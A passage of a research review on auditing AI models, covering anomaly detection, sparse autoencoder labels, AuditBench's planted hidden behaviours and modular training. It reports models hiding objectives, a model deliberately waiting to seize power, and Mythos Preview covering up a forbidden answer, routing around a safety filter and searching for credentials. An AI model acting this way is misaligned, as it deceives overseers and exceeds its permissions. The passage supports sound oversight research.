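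This procedure's results depend on how finely the program divides the reasons. The Alignment Research Center considers a case with a billion equally common reasons and a limit of one in a billion. The program could then drop any single reason, so it would flag a harmless case that depended on one of them. If it could exclude individual examples, it could make any case look unusual. The Center proposes using a lower limit and allowing only reasons that behave like separate terms in a sum, but it has no exact definition of such reasons for real networks.

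If the reasons for a model's behavior are described too broadly, nothing looks unusual. Filan points out that a model might always be waiting for a chance to take over, in which case it would behave well in testing and seize power later for the same broad reason.

### What counts as the same reason

Filan asks about an AI that checks the date every day and plans to behave well until day 50. If testing stops at day 40, the AI runs the same check on day 50 as in every test. Xu replies that any explanation of its good behaviour in testing must include that the check always found it was too early. That is no longer true on day 50, so the AI should be flagged. But Xu admits that the same rule could flag a harmless model the first time it sees a new year.

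Ramana Kumar raised a related problem in the forum discussion of Paul Christiano's original proposal (paulfchristiano, 2022). He suggested that the part of a network that seems to represent an object staying put might represent something else that coincides with it in the trusted examples. The usual explanation could then also cover a theft. Even assuming that the network's concepts are arbitrarily strange, Christiano couldn't construct a case where this happens, and he tentatively believed it was impossible. Kumar also argued that the approach is unfalsifiable, because a counterexample would need a network that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and he thinks these two conditions conflict. Neither of them can settle the matter without an exact definition of an explanation.

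Even clearly different mechanisms might be hard to tell apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime. The test raises a smaller number *a* to the power *n*, divides by *n* and checks whether the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). A small change to the test excludes these exceptions. Christiano says he knows of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient program can't tell apart, but he has no general argument that such a program always exists.

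### False alarms and the people who answer them

If guards had stopped a thief in only 0.5% of the trusted examples, the program could have dropped that reason too. It would then flag a successful defence as suspicious, as it does tampering. The Alignment Research Center considers this a more serious problem than occasional false alarms on familiar cases, because people often want AI to solve problems in new ways.

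The Center's tentative solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. The program could therefore look for the earliest shared cause of the two readings and accept any defence that produces both readings through that cause. The Center put this idea aside until it has a better account of explanations.

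A reader of the proposal asked how the method could apply to a new cancer drug, since there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient may recover for a new reason, as long as the patient appears healthy on camera for the usual reason. This narrows the problem, but the auditor must still decide which parts of the process may change.

Xu thinks false alarms are manageable when new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. After a million clean examples, even flagging anything absent from them should produce a false alarm only about once in a million cases, because anything much more common would probably have appeared already. This reasoning fails if conditions change after the trusted examples are collected.

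Someone also has to decide what to do about each alarm. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a system that handles a million requests a day would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The Center suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but acknowledges that a shutdown could itself be disastrous and that people may be unable to judge the case even after seeing it.

### Facts that the weights don't explain

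A language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" because that fact appeared in its training text. Nothing in its weights explains why Australia chose Canberra, so any explanation of the model has to take the fact as given. But an explanation that takes too much as given can miss what an audit needs to find. "The model behaves well when asked to" may also be a regularity in the training data, and if we took it as given, we couldn't distinguish an honest model from one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

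The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, suggests treating the world and the model differently. Researchers could learn from samples how often users ask for homework help or relationship advice, because nobody has optimised the world to fool them. They would still have to analyse the model's weights without trusting samples of its behaviour, because training may have optimised those weights to look good to people. This distinction is harder to apply to facts about the world that are stored in the weights, and the Center has spent little time on the problem.

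### Tests on "quirky" language models

Researchers have tested simpler detectors that look for statistical outliers in a network's activity. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

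The researchers trained the detectors to recognize normal processing using easy questions with four Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. One typical detector measured how far a layer's activity was from its average on those easy questions, adjusting for how activations normally vary together. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random Bob case as more unusual than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

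This detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Another, which could also study the unlabelled test cases in advance, averaged 0.94 and 0.79. But the results varied greatly between subjects:

| Questions | Mistral, average of detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average of detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
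| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Some low scores can be explained without faulting the detectors. On several other subjects, Llama never properly learned to answer differently for the two sets of names, so there was little to detect. In the population questions, the correct answers also switched from "true" among the easy questions to "false" among the hard ones. The sentiment result is harder to explain this way, because Llama had learned the difference well and most detectors still missed it.

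The closest parallel to the vault is a question where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, because the model then produces the same output for a different reason. On these questions the typical detector scored 0.83 on Mistral, slightly better than its 0.79 on questions where the two answers differed. This is encouraging, but the detector may have been responding to the model's processing of a Bob-like name, not to a different way of reaching the answer. The researchers had added more names because they suspected that detectors were relying on them, and detection did become harder in most subjects.

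Some detectors used sparse autoencoder features, which researchers often try to label. On Llama, a detector that counted features never active on the trusted questions also averaged 0.74, and its results across subjects and layers correlated at 0.99 with the typical detector's. Detectors based on the estimated effects of attention heads differed more, with a correlation of about 0.60 on Mistral, but they performed worse overall.

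These detectors used whole layers, attention heads or autoencoder features as their units, not clustered modules, so the study did not test whether modules would work better. Regrouping the same activations might make little difference, since the activity-based detectors agreed closely. Modules based on effects might add more, because Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons by their effects gives different results from grouping them by what drives them. The Center's own proposal divides the explanation into reasons, not the network into modules. The Center expects that honest and deceptive behaviour may use the same parts of a model, in which case checking which modules are active could miss a change from one to the other.

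Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may help in low-stakes uses, where developers can collect failures and improve the detector over time. High-stakes uses, where the detector has to catch the first failure, probably need advances in both detection and evaluation. Even a detector with a score of 0.85 would catch only about 19% of abnormal cases if it falsely flagged 1% of normal ones, assuming the anomaly scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

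### Estimating behaviour from the weights

A program needs a good explanation of a network's usual behaviour before it can check whether that explanation still applies. The Center now works mainly on finding such explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View* lists anomaly detection as optional and says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Since 2025, the Center has judged its methods by whether they can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Such an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe could support a safety claim directly, without an alarm, but somebody would still have to define a catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* assumes a separate program that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, and warns that a smarter model might fool that program.

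Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report the Center's main result so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied simple layered networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their program describes the inputs with cumulants, which are statistics that include averages, covariances and measures of departure from a bell curve. It then uses the weights to estimate how each layer changes these statistics. The last layer's statistics include the average output, so the program can estimate it without running the network on any input.

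For networks of a fixed depth with *n* neurons per layer, they proved that the program can reach a sufficiently small typical error ε in time proportional to *n*/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², so the program's advantage grows with width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLUs. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling.

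The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. When an event is rarer than one in *N*, sampling *N* inputs gives a worse estimate than guessing zero. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the program estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error under 30%. An auditor could use such a method to estimate the risk of a failure that never occurred in testing.

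However, these networks were untrained. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) calls the result part of the "base case" and explains that training can make some of the statistics the program ignores much more important. The Center hopes to record which ones matter as training proceeds but doesn't yet have a method.

In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano, who has come back to lead the Center, says he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems but can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

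## What labelled components have contributed to audits, and how labels mislead

The Alignment Research Center wants alarms that work without labels for a model's components, but Anthropic already uses such labels to investigate its own models. It splits a model's activity into components, labels them with phrases such as "security bypass", and investigates when worrying ones become active. This works only if the labels are accurate and give investigators information they would not get by talking to the model.

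### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction, a mixture of many neurons' activity. The directions overlap slightly, but the features interfere little with each other as long as only a few are active at once.

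A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x* is the list of activations in one layer, each *d* is a learned direction, and each *z* is the strength of one feature. The autoencoder's encoder calculates the strengths from *x*, and its decoder adds the directions back together. Training rewards an accurate copy of *x* and keeps most strengths at zero. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features, of which about 80 to 320 were active at a time, depending on the setting.

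The features come without names. Usually another language model reads the passages on which a feature was most active and writes a short description, which becomes the label.

### Audits of models with a planted secret

To measure whether a tool helps an audit, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), researchers trained a model to conceal that its objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score from the training process in ways its designers didn't intend. Three of four teams found this objective without being told what to look for, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. That count doesn't show how much labelled features contributed compared with everything else the teams did, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test.

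Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from fictional documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess by giving it evasive answers to imitate, and in a harsher version they also penalised confessions.

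The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model in each configuration.

The most useful tools got a model to produce unusual text. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a raw passage. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling forces its reply to begin with chosen words. These tools helped only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them.

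| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activity towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

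Five of the tools used the model's internals. After the gentler concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents, but left it at about 34% on models trained with conversations. After the harsher training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

Sparse autoencoder labels helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts on the easiest version of the model. With the labels, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because labels about governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. However, with generated prompts for text completion or prefilling, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

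In another case the labels were apt, but the audit still failed. The model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and one of its active features was labelled with the input and output formats of competitive programming. The auditing agent saw this label but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The label did not mention cheating, so the agent would have had to think of cheating on tests itself.

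The benchmark may understate what features can do. The agent saw only the features active on 50 fixed prompts, so it couldn't check which ones became active when a conversation turned to a suspicious subject. The autoencoder had been trained on the original Llama, before anyone planted a behaviour. A more capable investigator might also have made better use of the labels. Still, Barez and colleagues report similar results from other research, where investigating agents gained no clear advantage from activation oracles (models that describe another model's activity in words).

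None of the AuditBench configurations gave the agent the training data, but user sampling could reveal some of it indirectly. The models that praised Anthropic researchers wrote messages in the voice of users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the models treated staff from different companies. None of the tools that used model internals helped with this behaviour.

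The success rates also overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, because it knew that something was hidden and had ten guesses. Nor do they show how often it would flag a benign model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

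An agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours through conversation alone, by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. But Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Features in a developer's own assessment

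A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes sparse autoencoder features as one of several experimental tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, describes a larger effort that included routine monitoring of features during training.

Anthropic identified features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

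The sorting matters because each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts by design. With 100 unrelated features, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one. An active "deception" feature is therefore a reason to read the transcript, but it doesn't show on its own that the model is deceptive.

Some of these readings were useful. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched a computer for files showing how its work would be graded, which it eventually found. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitoring had revealed. It doesn't report how many serious problems the monitoring missed, and an auditor would need to know that before treating inactive features as reassuring.

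Features can also provide evidence about intent. In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without saying so. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared. The cover-up was detectable without features, because the model had written in its reasoning that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

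In another episode, the labels alone would have suggested the wrong conclusion. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then left a gap in the script where the user could add the permission later. Features labelled with evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, but a tool that translates activations into sentences described the model as believing that the workaround was legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting around a check, not that it believed doing so was wrong. The label "policy violation" fits both, so an auditor can't use it alone to determine whether a model is acting in bad faith.

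That translation tool can itself invent details, so it can't settle such questions. The card also uses "emotion vectors", directions found by comparing the model's activity on stories about characters with different feelings. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the card doesn't report results from its two main sets of tools together on the episodes that matter most for alignment, which leaves two competing explanations open.

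Anthropic had difficulty connecting changes in behaviour during the later stages of training to particular features. In some cases, it instead searched the training data for key phrases and traced unwanted behaviour to the examples that rewarded it.

Anthropic used this kind of evidence again in its later card for Mythos 5, where it reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model knows some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Such evidence can help explain observed bad behaviour, but it is harder to use to support a claim that a model has no hidden bad behaviour.

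For both AuditBench and the Mythos Preview card, researchers worked with directions in the model's activity, which they labelled or chose for their meaning. None of the 13 AuditBench configurations used graph clustering, and the card doesn't list it among its recurring methods. The results therefore test labelled components, not modules found from a network's wiring.

### Good scores on random networks

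If a label score shows that researchers have found something a network learned, the score should fall sharply when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activity, and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, they gave a language model passages with certain words marked and asked it which marks correctly showed where the feature was active.

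In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones, so the test has some use there.

Labels on a random network can be accurate. A random network still gives the word "river" a consistent pattern of activity, so a feature can respond to "river" and be labelled correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, but the label scores didn't reflect this difference. A high score can therefore show that a label describes a feature's activity without showing that the network learned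 to use the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues restricted the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values. In a third, they let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Restricted autoencoders |
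|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copied activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These restricted versions were not completely random, because training could still adjust everything the researchers hadn't fixed. In the third version, a direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a good deal of room to learn. The close scores make it hard to treat a label score of 0.90 as evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, though they don't prove that ordinary features are meaningless.

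Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, every design reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

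This is a problem for auditors, who are often looking for something rare. A model that deceives people once in 100,000 conversations may have a feature for it that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text never isolates. This is only a possibility suggested by artificial data, and the result depends on the autoencoder's design. The best design recovered 99.9% of the directions when all of them were equally common.

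### Features that change from run to run

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activity can also learn different features, just as Bushnaq and colleagues got different results when they repeatedly decomposed the same weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers that training started from. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

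The missing 70% may matter less than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. Features that reappeared reliably accounted for most of the success in reproducing the model's activity and predictions. The unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

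Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features often come from a stable subspace that each run divides differently. Suppose a model represents two related ideas in a plane. One run might describe that plane with directions pointing north and east, and another with directions pointing north-east and south-east. An auditor comparing individual features would find no match, even though both runs found the same plane. In such cases the subspace is a better candidate for a module than any single labelled feature, but researchers usually label single features.

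A larger autoencoder can also split broad features into narrower ones, as larger transcoders did. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem, feature absorption, which is more dangerous because it creates gaps that a label hides. A feature may activate on words that start with "s" but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Someone who checked the feature on "sand", "silver" and "song" would think the label was correct. If a "deception" feature had a similar gap for deception about test results, a monitor that relied on it would miss those cases.

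Researchers can look for such gaps by training a simple classifier to detect the same concept as the feature and examining the inputs where the two give different results. This requires labelled examples of the concept, which are easy to get for words that start with "s" but much harder for deception.

### Labels that fail when someone changes the feature

A label based on the passages that activate a feature can mislead researchers about what will happen when they strengthen the feature, which they do by adding more of its direction to the model's activity. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested this on a feature of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because the passages that activated it most were ones in which the model says that it is only an AI. The unmodified model gave such disclaimers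 in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. The label implied that strengthening the feature would produce more of them, but at a moderate strength the model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared completely.

Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so part of the change was damage to the model. A similar switch in Gemma-2-2B, from disclaimers to speaking as a collective "we", was cleaner. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 of Qwen's features for other coherent switches and found none, because the model's writing had already broken down at the strengths that changed its style. Their examples show that a label can fail in this way, but not how often.

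Other evidence suggests the problem is fairly general. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recount that when Huang and colleagues tested labels by changing neurons, even labels that had seemed very reliable predicted little about the effects. In another study, the features that responded most clearly to a concept were rarely the ones that most clearly promoted it in the output. A good descriptive match is therefore weak evidence of a causal match.

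Anthropic studied a transcript in which Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials it had not been given. Strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced it, because the model no longer considered searching the memory. In other situations, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more common, but a larger one made it less common. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. A developer who deleted the feature because of its label might therefore also remove some of the model's caution.

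Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. A label that passed a causal test on one version of a model may therefore need retesting on the next. This applies to the card's own analyses, which examined earlier versions of Mythos Preview.

Researchers can also name a direction after the examples they used to find it. The "honesty" direction in AuditBench came from a single pair of conversations that differed only in the last reply, one honest and one deceptive. When Sheshadri and colleagues added it to a model's activity, the model often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigating agent wasted time on false leads. The direction seems to have made models more likely to confess, whether or not the confession was true. Barez and colleagues report that directions found with one dataset often work less well on related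 tasks, perhaps because they capture surface patterns in the examples.

Labels do sometimes pass this kind of test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited road images by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which features of a driving model responded. When they then strengthened those features directly, the ones that had responded more strongly to the edits tended to make the model brake harder. Stop signs and pedestrians may be favourable cases because the correct reaction to them is nearly always the same, whereas a model can react to the idea of unsafe code by writing it, avoiding it or warning about it.

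Changing features one at a time can also hide what they do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", which have no apparent connection to recipes. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when any one of them was suppressed, but suppressing all three produced recipes with placeholders where the content should have been. A strict automatic check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers made equally large changes in random directions.

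### From a labelled feature to a safety claim

Barez and colleagues say false confidence may be the most insidious risk of research on models' internals. They imagine a safety team that picks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. Features with harmless labels could still contribute to deception, much as the "wonder" feature contributed to recipes. In another hypothetical case, researchers analyse 30% of a model's computation and find no mechanism for deception, but the other 70% remains unexamined.

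Even an analysis of every feature in an autoencoder would not solve this problem. The autoencoder is a separate network that imitates the model's activity, possibly by a different method from the model's own. The model may therefore have a mechanism for deception even if the autoencoder has no feature for it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what they examined. The evidence can support a claim that no deception mechanism was found among the 10% of components with the most estimated influence, but not that the model has none. They also recommend combining such analysis with tests of behaviour and, where possible, formal verification.

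An auditor who relies on a feature's label needs evidence that the label holds on new inputs, that changing the feature by different amounts has the expected effects, and that other features don't take over its role when it is removed. A convincing label that fits a few striking passages provides none of this evidence.

Auditors may still need correct labels, even though many labels are wrong. AuditBench can't settle this, because its researchers chose behaviours that appear in the models' outputs and confirmed that they did, so a good enough set of prompts could expose every one of them. If a model intended to deceive people but had not yet had an opportunity, its outputs would not reveal the intention. To find it, an auditor might need a component that actually tracks it, and a feature labelled "deception" might not track it.

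## Training a network to have separable or labelled modules

The labels discussed so far describe parts of networks whose training did not encourage separable modules. A developer can instead train a network to form them. One option is to reward the network for separating into modules without specifying what each module does. Another is to set aside certain weights for a chosen concept, such as virology, and train the network to store what it learns about that concept there.

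### Rewarding separation

Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss usually measures only the network's errors, but a developer can add a penalty for poor separation. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* bases its penalty on the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. If the *k*th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the network divides easily into *k* groups, so the training minimises

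errors + 0.1 × (λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)

where λ₂ is the second smallest eigenvalue, and so on. The researchers trained ten small networks with this penalty and ten without it, on images of digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

| Training | Normalized cut | Average for shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
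| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

According to the paper, the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. Before pruning, it did not reduce accuracy, but the networks trained with it scored worse than their shuffled copies, so the penalty had mostly changed the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. After pruning, seven of the ten networks scored better than all their shuffled copies, compared with four of ten without the penalty. But the error rate was then 10.4% instead of 6.6%, and about 46% of an average group's link strength still led out of the group.

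The researchers also tried a method that needs less computation. Before training, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average weight the same. They then trained the network as usual. Fully connected networks became more clustered with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers could not get convolutional networks to cluster with either method.

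Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler score for each weight matrix:

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training minimises the network's errors minus λ*C*, where *C* measures how separate the clusters are and λ sets how much that counts. The researchers assign neurons to clusters arbitrarily before training, usually in four equal blocks, so they choose the boundaries but not what each cluster computes. When an algorithm divided an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, *C* was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. A one-layer transformer trained with this *C* term learned clock arithmetic perfectly, with every matrix fully separated.

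The researchers tested each cluster by switching it off, and then by running the network with only that cluster on. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in ordinary networks also specialised in classes. In a Gemma language model trained on chemistry problems, clusters hardly specialised with or without the reward. An earlier version of the paper, *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, reported that most examples needed only one or two clusters of a modular model. The current version finds that one cluster of GPT-2 or Pythia usually can't handle an example alone, whether or not the model was trained for separation. This fits the finding in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that only extreme separation reliably produces specialisation.

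Separating the modules did make circuits smaller. For each class of photograph, the researchers pruned the classifier down to the weights needed for that class. Ordinary networks kept an average of 61% more weights than modular ones, so an auditor of a modular network would have less to examine.

Clusters can be isolated from each other without specialising in anything people recognise. Suppose a hospital's network has one cluster that leads to the drug dose and another that leads to a message on a screen. If every path from the message cluster to the dose contains a weight of zero, nothing in the message cluster can change the dose. An auditor can confirm this by reading the weights, and a proof about the dose can leave out the message cluster.

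A high score is not enough for this, because a *C* just below 1, like a low normalized cut, still allows a single crossing link with a large effect. The auditor would also need a bound on that effect. In the language models, Golechha and colleagues separated only the matrices that process each token on its own. Attention layers can still carry information from one cluster to another, so the clusters are separate within a layer but not across the model.

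### Assigning a concept to chosen weights

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. For each weight, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. Where a layer would normally pass on an activation *a*, it passes on

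*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*)

Here stop(*a*) has the same value as *a*, but the training program treats it as a constant. The sum is therefore always *a*, and the network's output doesn't change. If *m* is 1, the example updates the weights that produced *a* as usual. If *m* is 0, it doesn't update them through that activation.

The researchers first tried this on a network that compresses an image of a digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. They used images of 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and images of 5 to 9 to train only the last 16. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

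They then tried to remove virology from a language model with 700 million parameters. During training, they routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and afterwards deleted those neurons. At first the deletion raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). Brief training on web text repaired most of the general damage. To simulate an attacker, the researchers then retrained the model on two of the biology texts. Its loss on biology stayed 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The gap was nearly as large when they ignored the 20 routed words, so the deletion had removed more than the vocabulary they marked.

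Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mask the gradients of the weights, which blocks some updates that the earlier method let through. Text marked as dangerous updates only a reserved set of weights. Some of the text marked as safe passes through the network with those weights set to zero, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network normally. The researchers used this method to confine biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a small model trained on Wikipedia. Training took about 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach a given level of general knowledge.

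Developers can also keep an assigned module and use it to check the network. Schwalbe and Schels searched a finished road-sign network for the digit "3", but they would also like developers to create such concepts deliberately. Suppose engineers build a road-sign network in two parts. They train the first part on photographs with labelled digits until it outputs the digits in each photograph, and the second part receives only those outputs. Engineers can then test digit recognition separately. Because each input to the second part stands for a known digit, a program can also check, on that part alone, that a 3 followed by a 0 never leads to "limit 80". This check would tell engineers much less if other activity could also reach the second part, because that part might then classify signs by their backgrounds instead of their digits.

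### Removing knowledge a model already has

Gradient routing has to begin before the network learns the concept, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move hazardous knowledge that is already spread through a mixture-of-experts model. They add eight experts to each layer, copied from existing ones that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They then train the model further so that it sends hazardous text to the new experts and handles general text with only the old ones. Finally, they delete the new experts and try to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge with a conventional unlearning method, which scrambles the model's activity on hazardous text.

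They measured hazardous biology with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. These are the results for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters:

| Version of the model | Score on hazardous biology |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% |
| Same, after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% |
| Cleaned up, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% |
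| Cleanup alone, without new experts | 41.6% |
| Same, after ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8% |

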